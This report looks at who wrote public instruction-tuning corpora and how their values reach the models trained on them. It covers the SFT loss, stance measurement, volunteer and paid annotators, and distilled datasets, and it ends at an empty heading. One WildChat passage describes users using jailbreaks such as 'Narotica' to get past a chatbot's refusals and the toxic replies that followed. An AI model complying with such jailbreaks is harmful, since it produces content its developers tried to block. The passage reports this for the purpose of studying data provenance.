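# Who wrote the public instruction-tuning datasets, and whose values they pass on to language models

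## What is an instruction-tuning corpus, and who counts as its author?

An instruction-tuning corpus is a collection of prompts, each with a written response, that developers use to teach a language model to answer as an assistant. Small ones hold about ten thousand such pairs, and large ones hold a million or more. Many are public, so anyone can download one and train a model on it. The responses cover spreadsheets and recipes, but also immigration, medical decisions and family quarrels, where a useful reply requires some judgment about what matters. That judgment depends on who wrote the response, and in many corpora the writer was another language model.

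### From base model to assistant

Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of general text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training assistants, gives an example. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since the prompt could plausibly begin a list of quiz questions. After instruction tuning, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

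Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings about this change. It trains the model to reproduce the responses in the corpus, given their prompts. Software first cuts each response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the writer in fact used. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the standard form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

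$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the writer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the writer's earlier tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$ with its current parameters $\theta$. If the writer began with "Yes" and the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. It would add 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.1 at 0.9.

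The loss in this formula falls only when the model gives more probability to the writer's words, whether or not they are true, useful or fair. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the combined probability of "No", "It depends" and every other opening. SFT therefore makes a model imitate whoever wrote the responses, including their opinions and mannerisms. The model also learns how common each answer is. If a corpus holds many near-identical questions and seven in ten writers opened with "Yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7.

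*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is more than simple imitation. It proves that the SFT objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers the rewards that would explain an expert's actions. On this account, a fine-tuned model also contains an implicit score for every token. The result matters for later training, but it barely weakens the dataset author's influence on the model, because the scores are those that best explain that author's choices.

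The RLHF Book explains that developers usually mask the prompt, which means they leave its tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. The person who wrote the prompt therefore doesn't directly influence the model's phrasing, but does decide which questions get answered.

Preference optimization usually follows SFT and makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form and preference tuning teaches taste. The best-known early recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings, then adjusted the SFT model to score well on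 the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Later methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) drop the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

### Where a value enters a record

In an invented record, the prompt is "Should our city ban private cars from the centre?" One writer responds, "Yes. Cars take up most of the street and pollute the air. Start with weekends, then make it permanent, with exemptions for disabled residents and deliveries." Another responds, "That depends on what your city can offer instead. A ban tends to clean the air and free up space, but it can hurt shops and people who commute from places without a bus. Residents should decide which of these matters more."

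Before either answer was written, somebody chose to ask about cars rather than rents, and chose the word "ban", which frames the policy as a prohibition, where "pedestrianize" would have made it sound like an amenity. The first writer supports the ban, while the second withholds a verdict. The tone differs too, because "foul the air" carries a reproach that "clean the air" does not. Caveats show whose interests a writer thought worth protecting, and the first writer allows for disabled residents and deliveries but leaves out shopkeepers and commuters. A third writer might have refused to answer, believing that an assistant should stay out of local politics, but that is also a judgement people disagree about.

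A reviewer who checked only for factual errors could accept either answer into the corpus, but a model trained on thousands of records like the first would differ from one trained on thousands like the second.

### Five roles

In this report, a value author is any person or model whose choices determine what the responses in a corpus endorse, refuse or leave out. Five kinds of work involve such choices, and a different party can do each one. The InstructGPT paper is useful for distinguishing these roles because it describes the work unusually openly, although the model's training data were never a public corpus.

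| Role | What the role decides | Who held it for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the prompt | Which questions come up, and in what words | OpenAI's customers; contractors for the earliest models |
| Writer of the response | Position, tone, caveats, refusals | Contractors, from a team of about 40 |
| Writer of the guidelines | What a good response is supposed to be | OpenAI's researchers |
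| Rater or filterer | Which text stays in, and which response wins | Contractors, who ranked outputs and skipped unclear prompts; researchers, who removed personal data |
| Compiler of the final mixture | Which sources go in, and how much of each | OpenAI's researchers |

The InstructGPT researchers named several groups they were aligning the model to. One was the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Another was the researchers themselves, who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They also named the customers whose prompts they used. Many of these customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, so the group leaned towards people connected to the company.

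The roles also interact, so it is risky to infer a corpus's values from the biographies of its response writers. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on crowdworkers who label data. Workers often see the client as better informed, and when an instruction is ambiguous they tend to guess what the client would want rather than use their own judgement. Most of that research concerns labels such as "offensive" or "not offensive", and workers who write whole paragraphs probably have more freedom to use their judgement. But what they write may still reflect the guideline writer's opinion. InstructGPT is a likely example. The model hedged too much on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because of their instruction to reward "epistemic humility".

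Denton and colleagues also report that dataset builders rarely record who their annotators were, and tend to select them by measures of quality without considering their backgrounds. For many corpora, then, the people who write the responses affect the model most directly but are the least documented contributors.

The compilers of a corpus are easy to overlook because they may write none of its text. WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, pairs prompts from ordinary users with replies from OpenAI's chatbots. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained models on WildChat but kept only the English conversations, a sensible choice for its purpose.

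### Measuring a value

Research on models' values needs something it can count. Bhatia and colleagues treat a value as a latent position behind a model's answers to questions that call for a judgement and that facts alone cannot settle. What they observe is the stance: the position that one response takes on a contested question, which they classify as support, neutral or oppose. A model's value on a topic $T$ is then its average stance,

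$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

where $x$ ranges over questions on the topic, $y$ over the responses that the model generates, and $p$ is the probability that a classifier, itself a language model, assigns to each stance. A model whose answers about car bans average 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose has that triple as its value on the topic. The same classifier can score the responses in a corpus, so a researcher can set the corpus and the trained model side by side in the same units. That is the main attraction of the measure.

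Stance differs from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives the example of calling a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in wording but supportive in stance. The three labels are also crude because a refusal and a carefully balanced essay can both end up as "neutral". Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, avoids this by dropping refusals before averaging, so two studies of the same model could report different degrees of neutrality only because they handle refusals differently.

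The wording of a question also affects the score. Chalkidis put supposedly neutral questions to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini in two versions. One inserted a topic into fixed templates, and the other was written by another language model to resemble real users' requests. On a scale from −2 to +2, where negative numbers mean urgency about the climate, the model scored −1.63 on the templated requests for information about climate change and −0.39 on the others. The templates contained the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Chalkidis's interpretation is that the model treated this phrase as asserting that the impact of climate change is severe, which the question was meant to leave open. Across all 18 neutral settings, the two versions differed by 0.42 points on average, mostly because of climate change and the war in Ukraine. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists other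 influences found in earlier studies, including the answer format, the order of the labels and the version of the model.

Some stances are more stable than this suggests. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tried five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 political issues. Several positions changed with the prompt, but no technique changed the models' stance on the blockade of Qatar. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier work in which models, large ones especially, gave consistent value judgements across paraphrases and languages. A difference that persists across many phrasings therefore deserves much more trust than a stance score from a single phrasing, which deserves little.

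A stance also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which values advice to a person with a dilemma should encourage, then had them write the advice. For GPT-4o, the match between declared and expressed values was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.3. It fell to 0.42 when the model reasoned in writing first. Values such as achievement and power that came up in the reasoning were often missing from the advice. The drop is small, and the judging model agreed only fairly well with human annotators, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap is enough to show that two models can reach the same stance after weighing different things.

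The values a model reports can also differ from how it behaves. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants, so the inconsistency is not unique to models. The models were still picking options from a list, which is different from acting in the world.

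A broader definition of values includes some of what stance leaves out. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, count as a value any normative consideration that appears to guide a response to a subjective request, including one that shows only in how the response frames the options. They found 3,307 values in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", neither of which is a stance on a political issue. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) condensed that list into four axes, including one from warmth to rigour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and Opus 4.7 towards rigour. Two such models could take the same stance on car bans but give a user quite different impressions of a plan to campaign for one.

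### When a model is the author

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Distillation is training one model, the student, on text that another, the teacher, wrote. In the simplest case, a developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad replies and runs SFT on the rest, using the loss given above. The student learns to imitate the teacher for the same reason it would have imitated a contractor, and the teacher is now the response writer.

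The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. A model that trains on its own filtered output uses synthetic data but has no separate teacher. In each WildChat record, a person wrote the question and a chatbot wrote the answer. In Alpaca, another widely used corpus, a model wrote the prompts as well as the answers. It did so through a procedure called Self-Instruct, which starts from seed tasks, which are human-written examples that show the model what kind of thing to generate. People still wrote Alpaca's seed tasks and compiled the corpus.

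Developers often use distillation to give a model another model's skills. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning patterns of its large R1 model to smaller ones. Quality and cost also favour distillation. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of around ten thousand examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT appeared, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. However, a developer who wants a teacher model's mathematical skill gets its whole replies, including any caveats and refusals.

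### Two claims to test

The first claim is that the values of a corpus's authors reach the models trained on it. For this to be true, the authors' values must show in the text they write, despite guidelines and filters, and the text must change the model in a way that outlasts later training. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances during training and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely set those stances and that preference optimization on standard datasets seldom moved them much. This finding supports the second condition but doesn't establish whether authors' values show in their text.

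The other claim is that chains of distillation make values uniform across the field. If a few teacher models write the responses for many corpora, and their students write responses for others, then dozens of apparently separate datasets may share one or two value authors. Bhatia and colleagues mention the danger of an "algorithmic monoculture" in connection with synthetic preference data. Homogeneity (the degree to which responses resemble one another, within one model or across several) was high in the Reddit dilemmas, where the choices of any two of the ten models, five American and five Chinese, correlated at 0.99 or higher. But models could also agree because they learned from much the same pretraining text, or because their developers wrote similar guidelines. To attribute this similarity to distillation, a study has to compare models that share a teacher with models that do not, while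 holding the base model fixed.

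## Who wrote the corpora made by people?

The human-written corpora that developers reuse most came from students, office workers, researchers, freelancers and thousands of volunteers. Some organisers counted and surveyed their contributors, while others published little beyond the name of the company involved.

### Old datasets with new instructions

By 2022 researchers in natural language processing had built hundreds of datasets for narrow tasks, such as summarising a news article or deciding whether a review is favourable. Adding a written instruction to such a dataset produced thousands of prompts and responses at once. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Super-NaturalInstructions* to collect 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, with about five million examples.

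Eighty-eight people contributed, some in response to a public invitation and others as students doing a class project at Arizona State University. Each submitted tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, where one or two other contributors reviewed them, usually over four to six rounds. Crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions, and one of the paper's authors made corrections. Wang and colleagues describe the 88 as coming from diverse locations and backgrounds but give no breakdown.

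These contributors wrote only part of the corpus. Their task definitions average 57 words, so all 1,616 come to roughly 90,000 words. The responses came largely from the older datasets and from by-products of earlier crowdsourcing projects, and some were answers to puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Wang and colleagues also encouraged contributors to reuse the original instructions where they existed.

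In a hypothetical case, a crowdworker in 2015 reads a restaurant review and labels it "negative". In 2022 a student adds the instruction "Decide whether the customer was satisfied." A model trained on the pair learns to give the crowdworker's answer to the student's question. The crowdworker didn't know the label would help train an assistant, and isn't among the 88. A one-word label can express little of a person's worldview, although labels such as "offensive" are an exception.

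FLAN, a similar collection from Google, is harder to trace. Wang and colleagues count 62 tasks and 620 instructions in its first version, from 2021, with instructions averaging only eight words. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes an enlarged version, *Flan 2022*, which merged the most popular earlier public collections and added new templates (fixed sentences with blanks that software fills from each record). Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, put it at 15 million examples. Its authors include everyone who labelled or wrote text for the earlier collections, and nobody has published a count of them.

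### Employees and researchers

Databricks, an American software company, asked its staff to write a corpus because its first Dolly model could not be used commercially. It had trained that model on Alpaca, whose text came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms of service forbade using that text to build a competitor. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that customers kept asking whether they could use Dolly commercially.

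Databricks therefore held a contest among its employees to write original material. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) mentions question-and-answer dialogue, summaries and creative prose among the material. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," Ghodsi said. In April 2023 the company released the resulting dataset, Dolly-15k, which contains about 15,000 pairs, under a Creative Commons licence.

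The number of writers is uncertain. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, writes that Databricks "recruited 5,000 employees", but according to Tech Brew, 5,000 was the size of the whole workforce. If everyone had taken part, each employee would have written three records on average, and in a contest a few keen entrants probably wrote many more. None of these accounts gives the writers' ages, jobs or nationalities.

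The prompts hint at who wrote them. When reviewers for the Aya project, described below, looked for Dolly prompts that would make sense anywhere in the world, they selected 200 from an initial 500. They rejected a question about why NFL football is called football when players mainly use their hands. Other Dolly questions invited an opinion, such as why people like comedy films.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote part of the corpus for *LIMA* themselves. They wanted to know whether a thousand good examples could turn a strong base model into an assistant. Eleven of the 15 authors worked at Meta. One group of authors wrote 200 training prompts, inspired by their own interests and those of their friends, and the team wrote the answers in a uniform, helpful tone.

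Of the other 800 examples, Zhou and colleagues took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Members of the three sites had written for other readers, and users' votes and moderators had filtered their posts before Zhou and colleagues chose among them.

Their own examples matter for values especially because they wrote answers to 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious element, partly or fully declining each and explaining why. A few colleagues therefore wrote the corpus's deliberate examples of when to refuse.

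### Paid annotators

Paid annotators wrote No Robots, which Rajani and colleagues released in 2023. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among 129 datasets, as an example of one that supports creative writing, but doesn't describe the annotators.

The label "human-generated" can include datasets that people only partly wrote. In the same catalogue, Zhang and colleagues apply it to Dolly-15k and OpenAssistant, but also to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They were classifying prompts, which are the only part of ShareGPT that people wrote.

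Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") needs similar care because it is a preference dataset. Each record has a conversation and two possible replies, one marked as better. Developers can reuse it for SFT by keeping only the better reply.

To build the dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They hired others on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour. They aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage. They had also tried workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested lower quality, though they did not test this systematically.

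Workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply, which produced about 118,000 comparisons. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which produced about 44,000.

The crowdworkers wrote the questions, and Anthropic's models wrote nearly all the answers. Late in the project, Upwork workers could edit a reply, but edits affected less than 10% of the data from that stage. Otherwise, workers influenced the answers by choosing between them, and Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons.

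The harmfulness data is a poor source of demonstrations. Workers kept choosing the worse reply, so the conversations deteriorate, and Bai and colleagues thought them "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

These workers are unusually well documented. A "select" group of about 30 received tasks regularly, and 28 of them answered an anonymous survey, along with 115 other workers. Of the select workers who responded, 68% were white, 46% were women and 71% had a college degree, compared with 82%, 52% and 64% of the others. The published results also cover age, sexual orientation and disability, but not politics or religion, which would be more directly relevant to the stances researchers measure in models.

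### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an attempt to do with volunteers what OpenAI had done with contractors. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 people contributed through a website. The corpus has 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Models wrote 8,576 of the messages, and people submitted the rest.

The site split the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, continue a conversation as the user, reply as the assistant, label messages for quality and spam, or rank competing replies. Several people could answer the same message, so each conversation grew into a tree. One person might write a question, two others might answer it, and several more would judge the answers.

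Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the release, 52,159 were still single prompts. The 10,968 completed trees contain 92,365 messages, or 57% of all messages, and Kilcher and colleagues recommend these for most training. They also masked the prompts in their own supervised fine-tuning. A volunteer who wrote only opening prompts therefore contributed no text for their models to imitate, and may not have influenced which questions the models learned to answer.

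English dominates because the project began in the English-speaking open-source machine-learning community. Spanish comes next because prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicised the project. Kilcher and colleagues thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting it on a large scale. Recruitment explains this distribution better than the number of people who speak each language, and a few prominent supporters changed whose writing the corpus contains.

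About 41% of the contributors surveyed had never worked on a community project before. Contributors received no money, but the site awarded them points, giving more for demanding tasks, such as replying as the assistant, than for writing a prompt. It ranked people on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and they rose to higher levels as they collected points.

Many of the points depended on other volunteers. Contributors earned more for an assistant reply if others later ranked it highly, and lost points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. This rewarded careful work, but it also gave contributors a reason to write what the community would like. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had received. Contributors also had to follow written guidelines and were not allowed to paste in ChatGPT's answers.

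Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. They warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented.

Information about the volunteers comes from a questionnaire that the organisers announced on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform. Of the 270 respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education and familiarity with AI varied widely.

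The 270 respondents were about 2% of the volunteers and were not a random sample. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the method favoured people who used Discord and were active around the time of the announcement. Yet in discussing the dataset's biases they write that "89.1% of the annotators identify as male", although that figure describes only the respondents. Given where the project began, young men may well have written most of the corpus, but the survey can't establish the proportion.

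### Aya

Aya began with a different complaint, that nearly all instruction data was in English. Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm, ran it as a year-long volunteer project. Singh and colleagues report 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and a finished dataset of 204,114 examples in 65 languages. The companion paper *Aya Model* (2024), about the model trained on this data, puts the number of countries at 110. It also calls the writers native speakers, although Singh and colleagues asked only that people could read and write a language comfortably.

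Aya volunteers could write a prompt and response from scratch, edit an existing pair or rate other people's work. About 139,000 examples are original writing, and 65,000 are edits. Two-thirds of the edits revise original Aya examples, and most of the rest improve machine translations or template-generated text.

Like OpenAssistant, Aya used points and leaderboards and did not pay contributors. They earned two points for an original example and up to three for an edit. Singh and colleagues attribute the contributors' motivation to community, identity and social justice, and some of their anecdotes support this. The coordinator for Telugu, a language of southern India, said the group had added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as it could find. More than one contributor wrote with their grandparents. People like these were consciously deciding how a culture should appear in a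 language model, which few annotators on a piecework site get the chance to do.

Aya collected personal details at registration, so its demographics don't depend on who chose to answer a later survey. About 68% of users identified as male and 28.5% as female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had the most users, with 346.

At most about 1,600 people, a little over half of those who registered, have text in the finished dataset. Singh and colleagues report a mean of 24.75 annotators per language across 65 languages, which gives a total of about 1,600, but this counts people who wrote in more than one language more than once. Contributors spent an average of five days contributing.

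The number of examples varies widely by language. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most, with 14,597, while Kurdish has 79. Much depended on whether a language had a few persistent contributors, so recruiting from more countries would not by itself have fixed this. Burmese had 35 volunteers at first, but they withdrew when civil war broke out.

Within a language, the work was often even more concentrated. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single writer. One contributor, who misunderstood the task, made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, nearly 2% of the whole dataset. The "prompts" were extracts from texts, and the "responses" were the text that came next.

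Aya therefore has diversity across languages but sometimes none within a single language. A model trained on its Zulu portion learns what one person considered a good answer. That person may have been an excellent writer, but cannot represent the disagreements among Zulu speakers.

### The record side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that the works named in this section give no figure or description.

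| Corpus and date | Size | Who wrote it | Recruitment and reward | Languages | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions, 2022 | 1,616 tasks; about 5 million examples | 88 contributors of tasks; number of earlier writers unknown | Public call and a university course; pay unknown | 55 | Unknown |
| FLAN, 2021 and 2022 versions | 62 tasks, later 15 million examples | Researchers, who wrote templates; earlier dataset writers; numbers unknown | Unknown | Mainly English | Unknown |
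| Dolly-15k, 2023 | About 15,000 pairs | Databricks employees; 5,000 invited, number who wrote unknown | Staff contest; prizes unknown | English | Unknown |
| LIMA, 2023 | 1,000 pairs | Some of the paper's 15 authors; website users, number unknown | Authors' own research; existing web posts | English | Unknown, apart from the authors' employers |
| No Robots, 2023 | Unknown | Paid annotators, number unknown | Recruitment and pay rate unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
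| HH-RLHF, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers wrote prompts and chose replies, total number unknown; models wrote replies | Mechanical Turk and Upwork; above California's minimum wage | English | Survey of 143 workers, mostly white and college-educated |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 161,443 messages | Over 13,500 volunteers; 8,576 messages by models | Open call; points, no pay | 35 | Survey of 270: 89.1% male, median age 26 |
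| Aya, 2024 | 204,114 pairs | 2,997 registered volunteers; exact number who wrote unknown | Open call; points and small gifts, no pay | 65 | Registration data: 68.1% male, over two-thirds aged 18–35 |

### Counting people and counting text

The SFT loss adds up over the tokens of the responses, so contributors who write more have more weight in training. Someone who wrote a hundred pages has about a hundred times the weight of someone who wrote one, although each counts once in a headcount.

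Imagine a project in which 1,000 volunteers write a million tokens of responses. Fifty of them, or 5%, write half the text, at 10,000 tokens each. The other 950 write about 526 tokens each. Suppose that 80% of the heavy writers favour banning cars from city centres, compared with 40% of everyone else, and that each person's view shows in what they write. The share of support among the volunteers is

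$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.42$$

while the share of the text by supporters is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.60$$

The ban has 42% support among the volunteers but majority support in the corpus. Even a perfect survey of every volunteer would therefore understate its support in the text the model is trained on.

The size of the gap follows a general rule. Let $n_i$ be the number of tokens that person $i$ wrote, $\bar{n}$ the average over all $N$ people, and $a_i$ equal 1 if the person has the trait in question and 0 otherwise. Then

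$$\frac{\sum_i n_i a_i}{\sum_i n_i} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_i, a_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

The first term is the share of the text written by people with the trait, and the second is the share of people who have it. The two are equal only if the trait is uncorrelated with how much people write. In volunteer projects, a correlation is likely for any trait connected with free time, confidence or enthusiasm for AI.

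When a few people write much of a corpus, it is also less varied than you would expect from the number of contributors. One common measure of this concentration is the effective number of contributors, which is one divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares of the text. For the imaginary project it is 190, so the text is about as concentrated as if 190 people had written equal amounts.

Real surveys reach only some contributors, which can push the result either way. If 20 of the 1,000 volunteers answered, a random draw would include about one heavy writer, and the result would be close to 42%. But active people are more likely to respond, as Kilcher and colleagues expected of their own survey. If ten of the 20 were heavy writers, the expected result would be 60%, which happens to match the text. To tell which had happened, the organisers would have to link each answer to the amount that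 person wrote, and respondents would have less privacy.

Early in the HH-RLHF project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Of the 143 people surveyed, 31% had no college degree, but the proportion was 18% among the select workers and 35% among the rest. If the select workers produced 80% of the data and output was equal within each group, people without a degree produced only about 21% of it. Output probably wasn't equal, but the estimate shows how much the answer can change when we count data instead of people.

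Counting examples can also mislead, because responses differ in length. In LIMA, the authors' answers and the wikiHow articles each make up 20% of the training examples. But the wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens and the authors' answers 334, so wikiHow supplies about 53% of the response text and the authors about 10%. In Aya, the average Yoruba response has roughly 25 times as many characters as the average Japanese one, although part of that difference comes from the writing systems.

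Developers change the proportions again when they mix corpora. For one of their models, Kilcher and colleagues combined 29,899 OpenAssistant examples with 14,250 from Dolly-15k and about 44,000 from four other sets. The mixture had roughly two examples from OpenAssistant volunteers for every one from Databricks employees, whose demographics nobody recorded.

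## Who stands behind the corpora written by other models?

A language model wrote the responses in most of the large public corpora built since 2023. People still wrote the first examples, picked the model and, for some corpora, asked the questions. Other people trained the model, usually for a company with no part in the corpus, and their judgments also affect its answers.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000 records

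In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) developed a way to produce instruction data with very little human writing. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. They aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model and didn't consult existing datasets. OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model generated the rest of the data.

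In each round, software draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3, a base model, continues the list from number nine. It then sorts the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a fixed set of labels, and all others. For the others, it writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks, it picks the label first and then writes a text to fit. Writing the text first gave lopsided examples, such as mostly correct sentences when the task was to spot grammatical errors.

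Filters then remove bad records. They drop instructions that mention images or graphs, answers that repeat the input, and any new instruction that looks too much like an old one. The test of likeness is a score called ROUGE-L, which in its standard form is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words, and $\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every earlier one. "Should our city ban private cars?" and "Should our city allow private cars?" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the pool would keep only the first to arrive. The filter keeps the wording varied but doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from the opposite question.

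Wang and colleagues obtained 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples for about $600 in OpenAI fees. One of them checked 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described valid tasks but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

Some seed tasks ask for a judgment. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a later variant of the method, reproduces a seed that asks how the stereotype "All Asians are smart!" can harm someone. The worked answer describes a child of Asian descent who struggles at school. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 an example that sorts opinions by American party, with healthcare for all under "Democrats" and lower taxes under "Republicans". GPT-3's pretraining text already covered both parties, so it learned little about them from this example. But Wang and colleagues point out that coding seeds make further coding tasks more likely, and the same presumably holds for seeds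 about stereotypes or American politics.

Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reused the 175 seeds in *Alpaca* with a different teacher. The eight authors, all at Stanford, replaced the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. They also simplified the pipeline and wrote a new prompt template. They generated 52,000 records, almost 300 per seed, for less than $500.

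Alpaca's change of teacher, from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, mattered more for values than its low price. The original GPT-3 was trained only on general text, so the answers in the Self-Instruct corpus come from the people who wrote that text and those who wrote the seeds. Text-davinci-003 was also trained on the judgments of people whom OpenAI's suppliers paid to rate answers, and those judgments influenced the answers Alpaca learned from. Wang and colleagues had already used text-davinci-003 to rewrite the answers in the Self-Instruct corpus while keeping the instructions, and a model trained on the new answers did about 10% better in human evaluation.

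### Conversations with ChatGPT

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how students and academics from five universities collected about 70,000 of these conversations to train a chatbot called Vicuna. They removed some inappropriate or low-quality material and split long conversations. In training, they masked the users' side of each conversation.

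ShareGPT contains conversations that ChatGPT's more enthusiastic users chose to make public, and they probably posted impressive or funny ones more often than dull ones. LMSYS had no plan to release its copy of ShareGPT, but researchers have worked with other copies. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) analysed one with 94,145 conversations and found that 92% of the turns were in English.

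To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on a public website, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone who agreed to let the researchers share the conversations could use them free and without an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 22% of the traffic came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, which may explain why the free chatbots were so popular there. English accounts for 53% of the turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

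An internet address isn't necessarily a person, and some of WildChat's later "users" may well have been programs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses a later version of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, and finds huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end. Its analysis stops at September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

Users around the world wrote the prompts, but OpenAI's models wrote every reply, GPT-3.5 in 76% of the conversations and GPT-4 in the rest. Replies average 441 tokens and user messages 296, so the models wrote about 60% of the text, including all of the part that supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to imitate.

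Users could still get replies that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Some pasted in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One, known as "Narotica", appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users, and automatic classifiers rated 62% of the replies to it as toxic. For those records, the user has a better claim than OpenAI to be the value author.

OpenAI also changed the model that wrote WildChat's responses partway through data collection. In April and May 2023, the chatbots' turns were toxic more often than the users' turns. The toxic share of replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to a model update on 27 June. A model trained on WildChat conversations from May 2023 will therefore learn different refusal behavior from one trained on conversations from August.

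### Rewriting and scaling up

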